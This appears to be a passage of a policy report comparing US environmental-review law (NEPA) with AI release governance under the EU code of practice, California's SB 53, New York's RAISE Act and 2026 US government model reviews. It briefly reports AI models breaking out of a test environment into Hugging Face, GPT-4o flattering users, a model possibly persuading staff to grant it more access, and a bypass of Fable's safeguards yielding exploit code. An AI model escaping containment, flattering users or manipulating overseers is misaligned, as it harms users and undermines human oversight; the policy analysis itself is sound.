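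The law addressed something close to exclusion by rule. Before 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed nuclear power stations, maintained that it had no authority over environmental harm other than radiation, so it did not have to decide whether a plant's hot waste water would kill too many fish. According to a ruling summarised in *Major NEPA Cases*, the new law meant that agencies were "not only permitted, but compelled" to consider such matters.

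### From proposal to recorded decision

The duty covers "major Federal actions", which the current text of the *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025) defines as actions under substantial federal control. A private project can therefore be covered if it needs a federal permit. The agency then chooses one of three levels of review.

| Level | When it applies | Share of reviews | Usual time |
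|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | The agency has already found that this kind of action normally does no significant harm | About 95% | Days or weeks |
| Environmental assessment | The agency expects no significant effect, or doesn't know | Under 5% | About 10 months for low-carbon energy projects |
| Environmental impact statement | The agency can foresee a significant effect | Under 1% | 2.2 years for those finished in 2024 |

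*Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) describes the five steps an agency took to produce a full environmental impact statement under the government-wide rules that applied until 2025.

1. The agency published a notice of intent, which described the proposal and asked the public for comments.
2. It wrote a draft comparing the proposal with other ways of reaching the same goal, and with leaving things as they were.
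3. The public and other agencies commented on the draft.
4. The agency considered the comments, responded and published a final statement.
5. After at least 30 days, it issued a record of decision.

The project cannot be built until the agency has finished and signed the record, whereas Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research ends whether or not anyone has approved the use.

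The comparison in the second step includes a "no action" option, so the agency has to describe the fallback. Oregon's voters apparently ignored the state aid their schools would receive if a budget vote failed, and a written account of what would happen if the budget was rejected might have corrected them. The current statute also calls for the agency to analyze the environmental harm from not going ahead. An agency considering a solar farm, for example, might have to count the pollution from a coal plant that would otherwise keep running.

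### A nuclear plant and a ski resort

The Atomic Energy Commission's first rules under NEPA complied with the act only formally. Its staff's environmental findings accompanied each licence application, but the hearing board did not have to consider them unless somebody raised an objection. The Commission also deferred to other agencies' standards on questions such as water pollution. Opponents of a nuclear plant at Calvert Cliffs, Maryland, challenged these rules in court.

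The challengers won in July 1971, when Judge J. Skelly Wright held in the D.C. Circuit's *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1971) that courts could make agencies follow NEPA's procedures. Wright wrote that the Commission could not "sit back, like an umpire" and wait for the parties to argue, but had to consider the environment on its own initiative at every important stage. It also could not rely on another body's standard, because a plant might meet the standard and still do more harm than its benefits justified. Environmental Law Reporter's *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971), a note published that year, recognised that every other federal agency could now expect courts to hold it to NEPA's procedures too.

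The Commission's hearing boards resemble OpenAI's launch review of April 2025, in which flattery would come up only if a tester raised it. Wright's ruling required the agency to raise the environmental question itself.

NEPA did not require agencies to reach any particular decision, and the U.S. Supreme Court made that limit explicit in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The Forest Service had approved a permit for a ski resort after a study that only outlined possible ways to protect wildlife and air quality outside the site. A lower court had required a complete protection plan and, where information was missing, a worst-case analysis. The justices unanimously rejected both requirements, holding that NEPA prevents "uninformed -- rather than unwise -- agency action". They also accepted the government's reason for dropping an earlier worst-case rule, that it overemphasised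 highly speculative harms. Agencies had to summarise the credible evidence instead.

### What the reviews cost

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published the shares in the table in 2014. They are rough estimates because most agencies count only their full statements. The Forest Service reported that exclusions made up only 78% of its reviews, and Ruple and Race found 63% at the Bureau of Land Management. In *NEPA by the Numbers*, Zapatka and Landau (2026) examined about 32,000 energy reviews and found that 91% were exclusions.

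The median time from notice to final statement for full environmental impact statements fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 years in 2024, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). The Council, a White House office that oversees NEPA, had earlier reported a mean of 4.5 years (Council on Environmental Quality, 2020), but that figure counted the time up to the signed decision, and a few extremely slow cases raised it. Fifteen of the 1,903 statements in the newer data took between 13 and 14 years.

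This time includes periods when no environmental analysis is being done, such as when a developer loses its funding or an agency puts the work aside. Agencies also took a median of 2.8 months to issue a decision after the final statement, although the rules required them to wait only 30 days.

Less is known about what the statements cost. Government Executive's *It's Hard to Know How Much Agencies Are Spending on Environmental Impact* (2014) reports that the Energy Department paid contractors a median of $1.4 million per statement between 2003 and 2012. Several other large departments kept no central record of their spending.

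### Whether statements change projects

Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment*, examined 108 impact statements spanning 22 years and concluded that public comments had substantively changed the decision in 62% of cases. Agencies credited the comments for changes to the alternatives under consideration in 69 cases and for changes to their plans for limiting damage in 45. They seldom switched to a new preferred option, though the study's abstract gives inconsistent figures for this (11%, and 21 of 104 cases).

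These figures rely on the agencies' own explanations, and an official who had already decided to move a road might still credit the public with the idea. The percentages also don't measure how much the changes mattered, and there is no comparison group of similar projects without statements.

But the study can't measure changes that people make to avoid a full statement. If a developer adds enough safeguards to bring the expected harm below "significant", the agency can issue a mitigated finding of no significant impact and stop at the shorter assessment. A developer may also abandon a bad site before an agency publishes anything. In Gary, campaigners kept quiet about smoke because they expected a fight. Developers might likewise improve a project because they expect to have to explain it in public, and the statistics wouldn't include that improvement.

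GAO also reported that agencies credit the reviews with finding design problems that would have been more expensive to fix later. That is plausible, but GAO found little information on the costs or benefits of NEPA reviews, so it is unclear whether the benefits exceed the costs.

### Ways around a full statement

An agency can still avoid the question by splitting a project into smaller ones. If it expects trouble over a 40-mile highway, it might propose four ten-mile sections, none of which looks significant by itself. By the time it reaches the fourth, stopping would make little sense because the other three are already built. The old government-wide rules required agencies to study connected actions together to prevent this. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, objected that the Agriculture Department's 2025 replacement rules handled such splitting inappropriately.

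Agencies can also avoid a full review by using exclusions, which suit routine work and seem to be used mainly for it. Zapatka and Landau found that solar projects with more generating capacity tended to get fuller reviews, and that many exclusions covered office tasks or research grants. But they warn against excluding an action merely to save time. Their data can't show how often this happens, because a count of exclusions doesn't show whether each action qualified.

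The law restricts how agencies create categorical exclusions. An agency needs grounds for believing that a kind of action normally does no significant harm, and under the old rules it had to reconsider an action in "extraordinary circumstances". Guidance from the Council on Environmental Quality (2010) added periodic reviews of whether each exclusion still made sense. Google's "experimental" label, which delayed the safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not have to meet a comparable test.

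### Obstruction or a useful check

Critics accuse environmental groups of using NEPA to obstruct projects they can't defeat otherwise, and congressional staff have called it activists' "weapon of choice". Ruple and Race tested this claim using 1,499 court opinions from 2001 to 2013 and estimated that only one in 450 NEPA decisions was litigated. But most NEPA decisions are routine exclusions, and the rate for large, controversial projects is probably far higher.

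An earlier study that Ruple and Race cite found that environmental plaintiffs won 35% of their district court cases, against 16% for other plaintiffs. The environmental plaintiffs evidently chose their cases with some care. But a developer who wins in court may still have lost a year of construction, and the prospect of a lawsuit affects even projects that nobody challenges. Officials add pages to the impact statement in case a judge later asks about something, which makes the statement harder for the public to use.

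Ruple and Race also found that agencies that spent less time on their statements were sued more often, and suggest that rushing reviews could increase litigation. But agencies do different work. The Forest Service, whose decisions about logging and wildlife anger someone whatever it decides, faced more than twice as many challenges as any other agency. Highway officials took longer than average over their statements and faced few lawsuits, but this may be due as much to the nature of road projects as to the care they took.

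The Center for Progressive Reform, a group that supports regulation, argues that environmental reviews are rarely the main reason a project is late. The pauses in the Council's data partly support this. Still, a median review time of more than two years is long for a power line that would cut pollution.

### New limits since 2023

Congress responded to the critics in 2023 by capping statements at 150 pages, or 300 for extraordinarily complex projects, and giving agencies two years to finish them. An agency can extend the deadline, but the developer can ask a court to enforce it. Developers may write the statement themselves if the agency evaluates it independently and takes responsibility for the contents. Since July 2025, a developer can get the statement within a year by paying 125% of the expected cost of preparing it.

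Agencies have shortened their statements only slightly. Zapatka and Landau found that the average energy statement fell from 317 pages to 269, and 35% of those issued since the change exceed 300 pages. Appendices don't count towards the limit. The amendments also had drafting faults. Legal Planet's *More Unforced Errors in the 2023 NEPA Amendments* (2024) points out that the new section on levels of review omits the words "major Federal action" and, read literally, would make the law's main trigger irrelevant.

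The Supreme Court then reduced the risk from lawsuits with its decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. Federal regulators had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. Their impact statement ran to more than 3,600 pages (opinion reproduced in Rieders Travis, *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*), but a lower court found fault with its treatment of the drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The justices reversed that ruling 8–0 in May 2025, though three of them joined a separate opinion (SCOTUSblog, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*). The Court called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025) and told courts to defer to agencies' reasonable judgements about what to study.

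According to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, the ruling also means that a court need not always cancel an approval when the impact statement is faulty. Glicksman (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, was sceptical of the Court's sudden, sweeping deference to federal agencies.

The part about drilling and refining matters most for nondecisions, because if every agency looks only at its own piece, nobody has to decide whether the whole scheme is worthwhile. The regulators still had a reasonable argument, since they had no power over refineries and a longer study wouldn't have given them any. Federal guidance issued in September 2025 applied the ruling widely. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews* explains that the guidance told agencies to consider only the "proposed action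 at hand" and not other projects separate in time or place.

The government-wide rules are gone too. Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026) attributes their removal to a 2024 court decision that the Council had no authority to issue binding rules, followed by an order from President Trump to withdraw them. The Council removed the rules in April 2025 and confirmed this in January 2026. It had received about 108,000 comments, most of them form letters, and changed nothing in response. It explained in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) that none had changed its view of its legal powers.

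Each agency now follows its own procedures, as the law firm Pillsbury notes. Some of the five steps above were never in the statute. Congress requires the first notice to ask for public comment, but the law doesn't mention a public draft or the 30-day wait. Agencies can keep both but now have more freedom to drop them.

### What an AI company could borrow

NEPA binds federal agencies, not companies that release models. But a developer could adopt its basic rule within days by requiring a named executive to sign a short record before any model moves to its next stage.

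The no-action option would also be worth copying. For a launch, it might mean keeping the current model for another month, and the record would have to cover the harm of waiting. For the ChatGPT update of August 2026, the record would have shown that OpenAI was accepting worse results on self-harm in exchange for a gain in factual accuracy.

A company could also list in advance the kinds of release it excludes from review. A faster version with the same behaviour might need only a line in the record, while a new training signal would always need a review. A warning from testers that a model felt wrong would count as an extraordinary circumstance. The review would have to cover the whole update, because the changes behind the flattering version of GPT-4o had each looked good separately.

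Frequent releases would be easier to handle with what NEPA calls tiering, in which one broad review covers a programme and shorter ones cover each project. Zapatka and Landau found that tiered statements took a median of 593 days, compared with 1,087 for ordinary ones, though the sample was small and the figure excludes the time spent on the broad review. A developer might review a model family thoroughly and then examine only what each update changed. NEPA lets agencies rely on a broad review for five years without checking it again, unless important new facts appear. ChatGPT did not exist five years ago, so a developer would need to repeat its broad review more often than that.

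Public comment would be much harder to copy. Few outsiders could say anything useful about a model they hadn't used, a detailed draft would help competitors, and even a 30-day wait would be longer than the gap between some of Google's recent updates. Yet the best evidence that impact statements change decisions concerns public comments. A record that only the company writes and reads might achieve much less, which is a reason to let embedded evaluators and dissenting staff add questions to the record and to require the executive to answer them there.

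A company also can't give itself the kind of court enforcement that NEPA received in *Calvert Cliffs*. The Atomic Energy Commission had a legal duty to consider the environment, but it still wrote rules that let its hearing boards ignore the environmental findings. Outsiders had to sue to change that, and they won more than 18 months after NEPA came into force. Users generally can't sue a developer for skipping a step in its own voluntary framework, and the developer can rewrite the step whenever it becomes inconvenient.

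## The EU code of practice and California's SB 53: duties to record a decision

Laws in California and the European Union now make it harder for a developer to drop a step from its own safety framework. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a large AI developer that fails to follow its published framework can owe up to $1 million per violation. Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the serious risks those models pose. Its code of practice specifies when they must decide whether the risks are acceptable.

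The effect on nondecisions depends on the exact duty at each stage. A law can require a developer to decide something, record its reasons or publish them. If it requires only a confidential report to an official, the model may be in use long before anyone else hears of it.

### A voluntary code for a compulsory duty

The EU's AI Act states the duty in general terms, and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) give the detail in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Signing the code is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers that don't sign must still show by other means that they comply with the Act.

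The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025).

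The Commission could not enforce the Act's rules on these models for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines through its AI Office. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Commission can also fine a developer solely for refusing to answer a request for information, as Stan (2026) noted in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

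### Which risks a developer has to consider

Every signatory must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do.

The developer also has to list other possible dangers to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, taking account of past incidents and near misses. It then works out which are "systemic". Roughly, a systemic risk comes from the abilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely.

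This search could have caught the flattery in GPT-4o. Public mental health is one of the examples that signatories must draw on when they compile the list, and the number of users is one of the factors they consider. A developer following the process would have had to ask whether an overly agreeable chatbot endangered its users' mental health. It might have concluded, perhaps wrongly, that the risk wasn't systemic, since a fairly weak model can flatter people too. But somebody would have had to make that judgment, and the developer has to describe its search to the AI Office.

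### Deciding that a risk is acceptable

For each risk, the developer defines measurable tiers of danger, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie above the level the model has reached. The developer may use other criteria if tiers don't suit a risk it found itself, but not for the four listed risks, which include manipulation. OpenAI has signed the code, so it now has to find a way to measure manipulation, although it dropped persuasion from its own framework in April 2025.

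The developer then compares the model with its risk tiers, leaving a safety margin in case the tests have underestimated the model or users get round the safeguards. It determines whether the risks are acceptable, both individually and together. Unless they are, it has committed not to continue developing the model, offering it to customers or using it. It must add safeguards, or restrict or withdraw the model, and then reassess the risks.

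The fallback is therefore that the model stays where it is until somebody decides, whereas Anthropic's 14-day wait simply expires.

### When the decision is due, and who makes it

A developer must complete the full assessment before it first puts a model on the EU market. It must repeat the assessment if it has reason to think its justification no longer holds, for instance because further training has materially changed what the model can do. For its most capable models, it must normally also send an updated report every six months.

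Between full assessments, the developer runs lighter tests at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in its framework. A trigger might be a certain amount of training, a new group of users or access to a new tool. Internal use before release mostly happens between full assessments. The commitment not to proceed covers the developer's own use of a model, but the code sets no separate deadline for a full assessment before staff start work. Kwon and Casper also point out that developers decide which changes are "material".

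Much as environmental law has exclusions for routine projects, the code lets a developer skip some of the work, including the public summary, if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must raise no materially different danger and score no more than slightly higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. The developer must justify this claim to the AI Office.

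Samwald and colleagues also describe who should be responsible. A board committee or similar body oversees the work, and the executives who run research or products manage the risks their work creates. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and must not also run research or products. An internal auditor or someone in a similar role tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate. A developer that does all this satisfies the code's requirement for clear responsibilities. The code doesn't specify which of these people must approve a release, so each company decides that in its own procedures.

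It must then explain what it did in a model report, which the AI Office receives by the day of a new model's release. The report has to contain:

- a detailed justification for finding the risks acceptable
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would stop holding
- an account of how the company made the decision, including any influence from outsiders
- the relevant test results, with at least five random samples from each test

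If the AI Office thinks a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can submit its full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send an interim report containing the reasons without delay. Google took about three weeks to publish its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the code, it might have had that long to submit the full report, but it would have had to give the AI Office its reasons at the start.

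The public gets much less, since signatories publish a summary only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information from it.

### What California requires

California relies more on publication. Its *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a developer can't avoid the law by counting only the training in its latest update. The law places heavier duties on large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

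SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or use one extensively inside the company. This requirement presupposes that somebody makes such a decision. The EU code forbids a release when the risk is too high, but SB 53 does so only if the company's own framework does.

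The developer also has to explain in its framework how it decides when a changed model needs a new public report. It sets these criteria itself but has to make them public. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

Developers must publish the public report before or when they release a new or "substantially modified" model. It contains basic facts such as the languages a model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report if it contains this information.

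Google could not have relied on the word "experimental" alone under this law, because a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to third parties. The definition excludes access given primarily to develop or evaluate the model, and Google could have argued that this exclusion applied because it had said it used experimental releases to collect feedback. That argument would have been difficult to make for a model available to hundreds of millions of people, but it might work for a smaller preview. For GPT-4.1, the amount of computing power used in training would have mattered more than OpenAI's view that the model was "not a frontier model".

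SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out an unsupervised cyberattack or evading human control. A chatbot that harmed thousands of users in separate private conversations wouldn't qualify, because the harm wouldn't come from a single incident.

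Large developers have to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models every three months, unless they have given the office another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Developers only have to report, and don't need the office's approval to use the model.

The law also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job includes dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state's Attorney General, among others. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any director accused in a report. This gives directors some information that the chief executive doesn't control. The rules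 probably wouldn't cover a tester whose only concern was that a new chatbot was too flattering.

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. Grounds include missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and a company's failure to follow its own framework.

### New York's amended RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The final version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and follow them, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amendment also defines these developers by revenue instead of computing power (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

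New York's law still differs from California's. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California usually allows 15 days. It has no whistleblower protections, and lawmakers dropped an earlier plan for third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also lets a new state office make rules, as Pozza, Scott and White (2026) note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. If its powers extend that far, the office could decide which changes to a model are substantial, which California leaves to developers.

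### A more persuasive update, step by step

Suppose a large developer has signed the EU code and updates a model it already sells in Europe and California. The new version is no better than the old one at science or programming, but it is much better at changing people's minds. The company considers the update minor. Staff begin using the new version on 1 February 2027, and the company releases it to the public on 1 April.

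| Step | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff start using the update | **Decide** that the risks of use are acceptable; the old assessment may still serve if quick tests show no material change | No direct duty to decide; the developer follows its own framework |
| Two months of internal use | **Record** key decisions; reassess if the old justification no longer holds | **Report** a summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment, confidentially and usually every three months |
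| The company considers release | **Decide** again after a full assessment, if the change is material; manipulation is a listed risk | No direct duty to decide; the law's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention persuasion |
| Release | **Report** the reasons to the AI Office; **publish** a summary if the risk calls for one | **Publish** a report if the update is a substantial modification |

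The EU process should make somebody decide about persuasion before 1 April. Calling the update minor doesn't help the company, because a much higher score on a persuasion test would mean that the model was no longer "similarly safe" for manipulation. But if the company's lighter tests cover only hacking and biology, it may not notice a material change, and the old assessment will stay in place by default. Whether the code works in this example depends largely on the trigger points and tests the company chose months earlier.

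The two months of internal use are even less certain. If a test in January reveals the change, the old justification is in doubt before staff start using the model. The company has a "reasonable amount of time" to update its report, and faces a firm deadline only if it wants to release the updated model. It has still promised not to use a model whose risks it hasn't found acceptable, but a company in a hurry might treat the February tests as part of an assessment it will finish in March.

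The AI Office doesn't approve the release either. The company must complete its updated report before 1 April, but it has five business days after approving the report internally to share it. The Office might therefore first read about the model's new persuasive abilities after Europeans have started using it.

Under the California law, the company could release the update without anyone deciding how much persuasive power is acceptable. It would have to apply its published definition of a substantial modification, but if that definition covers only weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, the law would not require a new report. Even if a report were required, its section on risk could leave out persuasion. The company might have to address persuasion if it thought the model could talk staff into giving it more access, since that could help the model evade control.

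The quarterly summary might also come too late. If the company sent its last one at the end of January, the next would be due at the end of April, four weeks after the release. New York's law will be in force by then, but it closely resembles California's, so it would probably add little in this case.

### The first year

Before August 2026, the AI Office mostly held technical discussions with developers about how they assessed risks. According to the European Commission, most of the relevant developers had signed the code and were applying it. On 24 August, three weeks after gaining its new powers, the office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of the most advanced models received extra questions about their duties on systemic risk. His firm represents developers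 before the regulator, so he had seen the earlier, friendlier approach first-hand.

The requests show that the office is checking, which a voluntary framework could not guarantee, but they don't show whether developers had made their decisions properly. It is also unclear how many long model reports the office can read closely. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the organisation Pour Demain had recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

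OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face from a test environment in July. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they learn that their model was involved, so OpenAI could have published the post first and still reported on time. Benifei's complaint suggests that officials depend on developers to tell them what happens inside their companies.

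There is less evidence from California. The state's emergency office and its Attorney General must publish anonymised reports on incidents and whistleblowers each year from 1 January 2027, but the summaries on internal use will stay confidential. Some developers have at least produced the documents, including OpenAI, whose May 2026 framework covers models under both the Californian and European laws. Such a document shows what the company has promised, but only its internal records could show whether it changed or delayed a launch as a result.

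### Thresholds that developers write themselves

Both regimes can be criticized for still letting developers set their own limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most of the frameworks it studied used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. It wasn't clear who had the final decision or a veto. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry.

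California's penalties might even make this worse. A company can be fined for breaking a promise to stop at a certain score, but it can hardly break a promise to "consider appropriate measures," so its lawyers have good reason to prefer the vaguer wording. Blocking tests create a similar problem, because a firm commitment gives staff a reason not to measure.

The defence of these duties is that outsiders can check a developer's reasons even if they had no say in the threshold. METR could find faults in Anthropic's risk report because Anthropic had written its argument down. California's law helps such critics by banning misleading statements and requiring developers to justify changes to their frameworks. A developer that drops a risk from its framework must now publicly explain why, and a weak explanation may embarrass it.

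This defence works better for the EU code, at least for the regulator. The AI Office sees the reasons without most of the usual redactions and can order changes. The code also requires the developer to state in advance what would prove its reasoning wrong. If a company writes that a model is acceptable as long as it is no more persuasive than a skilled human, an official can later check new test results against that condition without deciding what the right threshold is.

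Requiring publication helps less with the persuasive update in the example. A report under California's law could be accurate and fully compliant without mentioning persuasion, because the law doesn't require the company to address it. Letting developers set their own thresholds seems tolerable if someone else writes at least part of the list of risks, as the EU code does. If developers also write the whole list, they control which risks get considered as well as the threshold for each.

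### Amodei's proposals for legislation

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants companies to assess risks earlier than either regime clearly requires. By his own account, Anthropic had long supported compulsory risk assessments for models on sale. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also called for regular public risk reports and independent evaluators. In his 30 November essay, Amodei extended the idea to models that customers can't yet use.

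In the example, the assessment he wants when internal use begins would be due by 1 February instead of 1 April, if the update counted as a new frontier model. The company would presumably deny that it did. Such a law would need a trigger based on what had changed in a model, or developers could keep using updates internally without an assessment.

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei also proposed compulsory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. The tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other important risks to national security. A company could no longer choose all its own tests, but testing for persuasion would be required only if officials considered it a national security risk.

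The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for this, to prevent arbitrary and secretive judgements. The proposals are unlikely to become law for now. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation that the incoming Democratic Congress passed.

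If Congress did take them up, it would have to decide what happens when an agency hasn't answered by the planned launch date. If the company may release the model anyway, an overworked agency could let a dangerous model through without ever deciding to. If the company has to wait, the agency must eventually say yes or no, but a slow one could delay harmless models for months.

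## The US government's reviews of new models in 2026

The US government has already faced the question of what happens if officials haven't answered by a model's launch date. In June 2026 it made Anthropic withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to hold one back. That month President Trump ordered officials to design a framework for testing new models before release. They finished it in early August, and the White House calls it voluntary but has not published it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, traces the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its unusual skill at hacking.

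### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to design a framework through which developers could show the government their most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency, determines which abilities make a model a "covered frontier model". The assessment process is classified and concerns advanced cyber capabilities.

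A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order does not limit how long those partners may have the model before the public does. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, notes that a draft in May had allowed the government 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14.

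The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance before release. Just Security, a legal affairs site, pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system through the order, because it invoked no statute that would support one. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so a developer that disagreed with the NSA about its model could not appeal under it.

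The threshold measures skill at hacking, so the order would not cover a model that was exceptionally persuasive but unremarkable at hacking. The finished framework seems to use somewhat different wording. In August, Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework covered closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define "state-of-the-art". The framework left out open models, which is strange if the aim is to find dangers before release, because developers cannot recall open models once people have downloaded them.

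### Three weeks without Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using both models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

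Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It understood that somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but the government had provided only verbal evidence. Anthropic had told the public at launch that no safeguard was perfect.

Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence for certain exports. These letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation a new regulation would need. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and doesn't publish them. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writes that this case was the first use of export controls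 to restrict access to an AI model.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users from a defined group of countries, including Russia and China, but it applied to every foreign national and didn't identify any military use. It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it, because the user receives only the model's answers and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that foreign competitors can copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers.

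A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June. Such a case is difficult to bring because the export control statute exempts most actions taken under it from the usual law on challenging federal agencies.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that Fable could help make a working cyberweapon. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused.

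Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a milder description. Researchers at Amazon got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including its own Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government could easily have repeated the test.

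If the result is right, withdrawing Fable did little to keep that technique from attackers. Officials may have considered this and concluded that the technique would unlock more serious abilities in Fable than in weaker models, or they may never have considered it. The letter doesn't compare Fable with other models, so readers can't tell which. An environmental impact statement would have had to compare the ban with leaving Fable on sale and with narrower measures, such as blocking only the reported technique.

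The dispute ended with that narrower measure. Anthropic trained a new filter that stops the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic. If CAISI did consider the old safeguards that strong, the case for an emergency withdrawal looks weaker. But outsiders have only Anthropic's account of CAISI's findings. Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration put the June order into effect.

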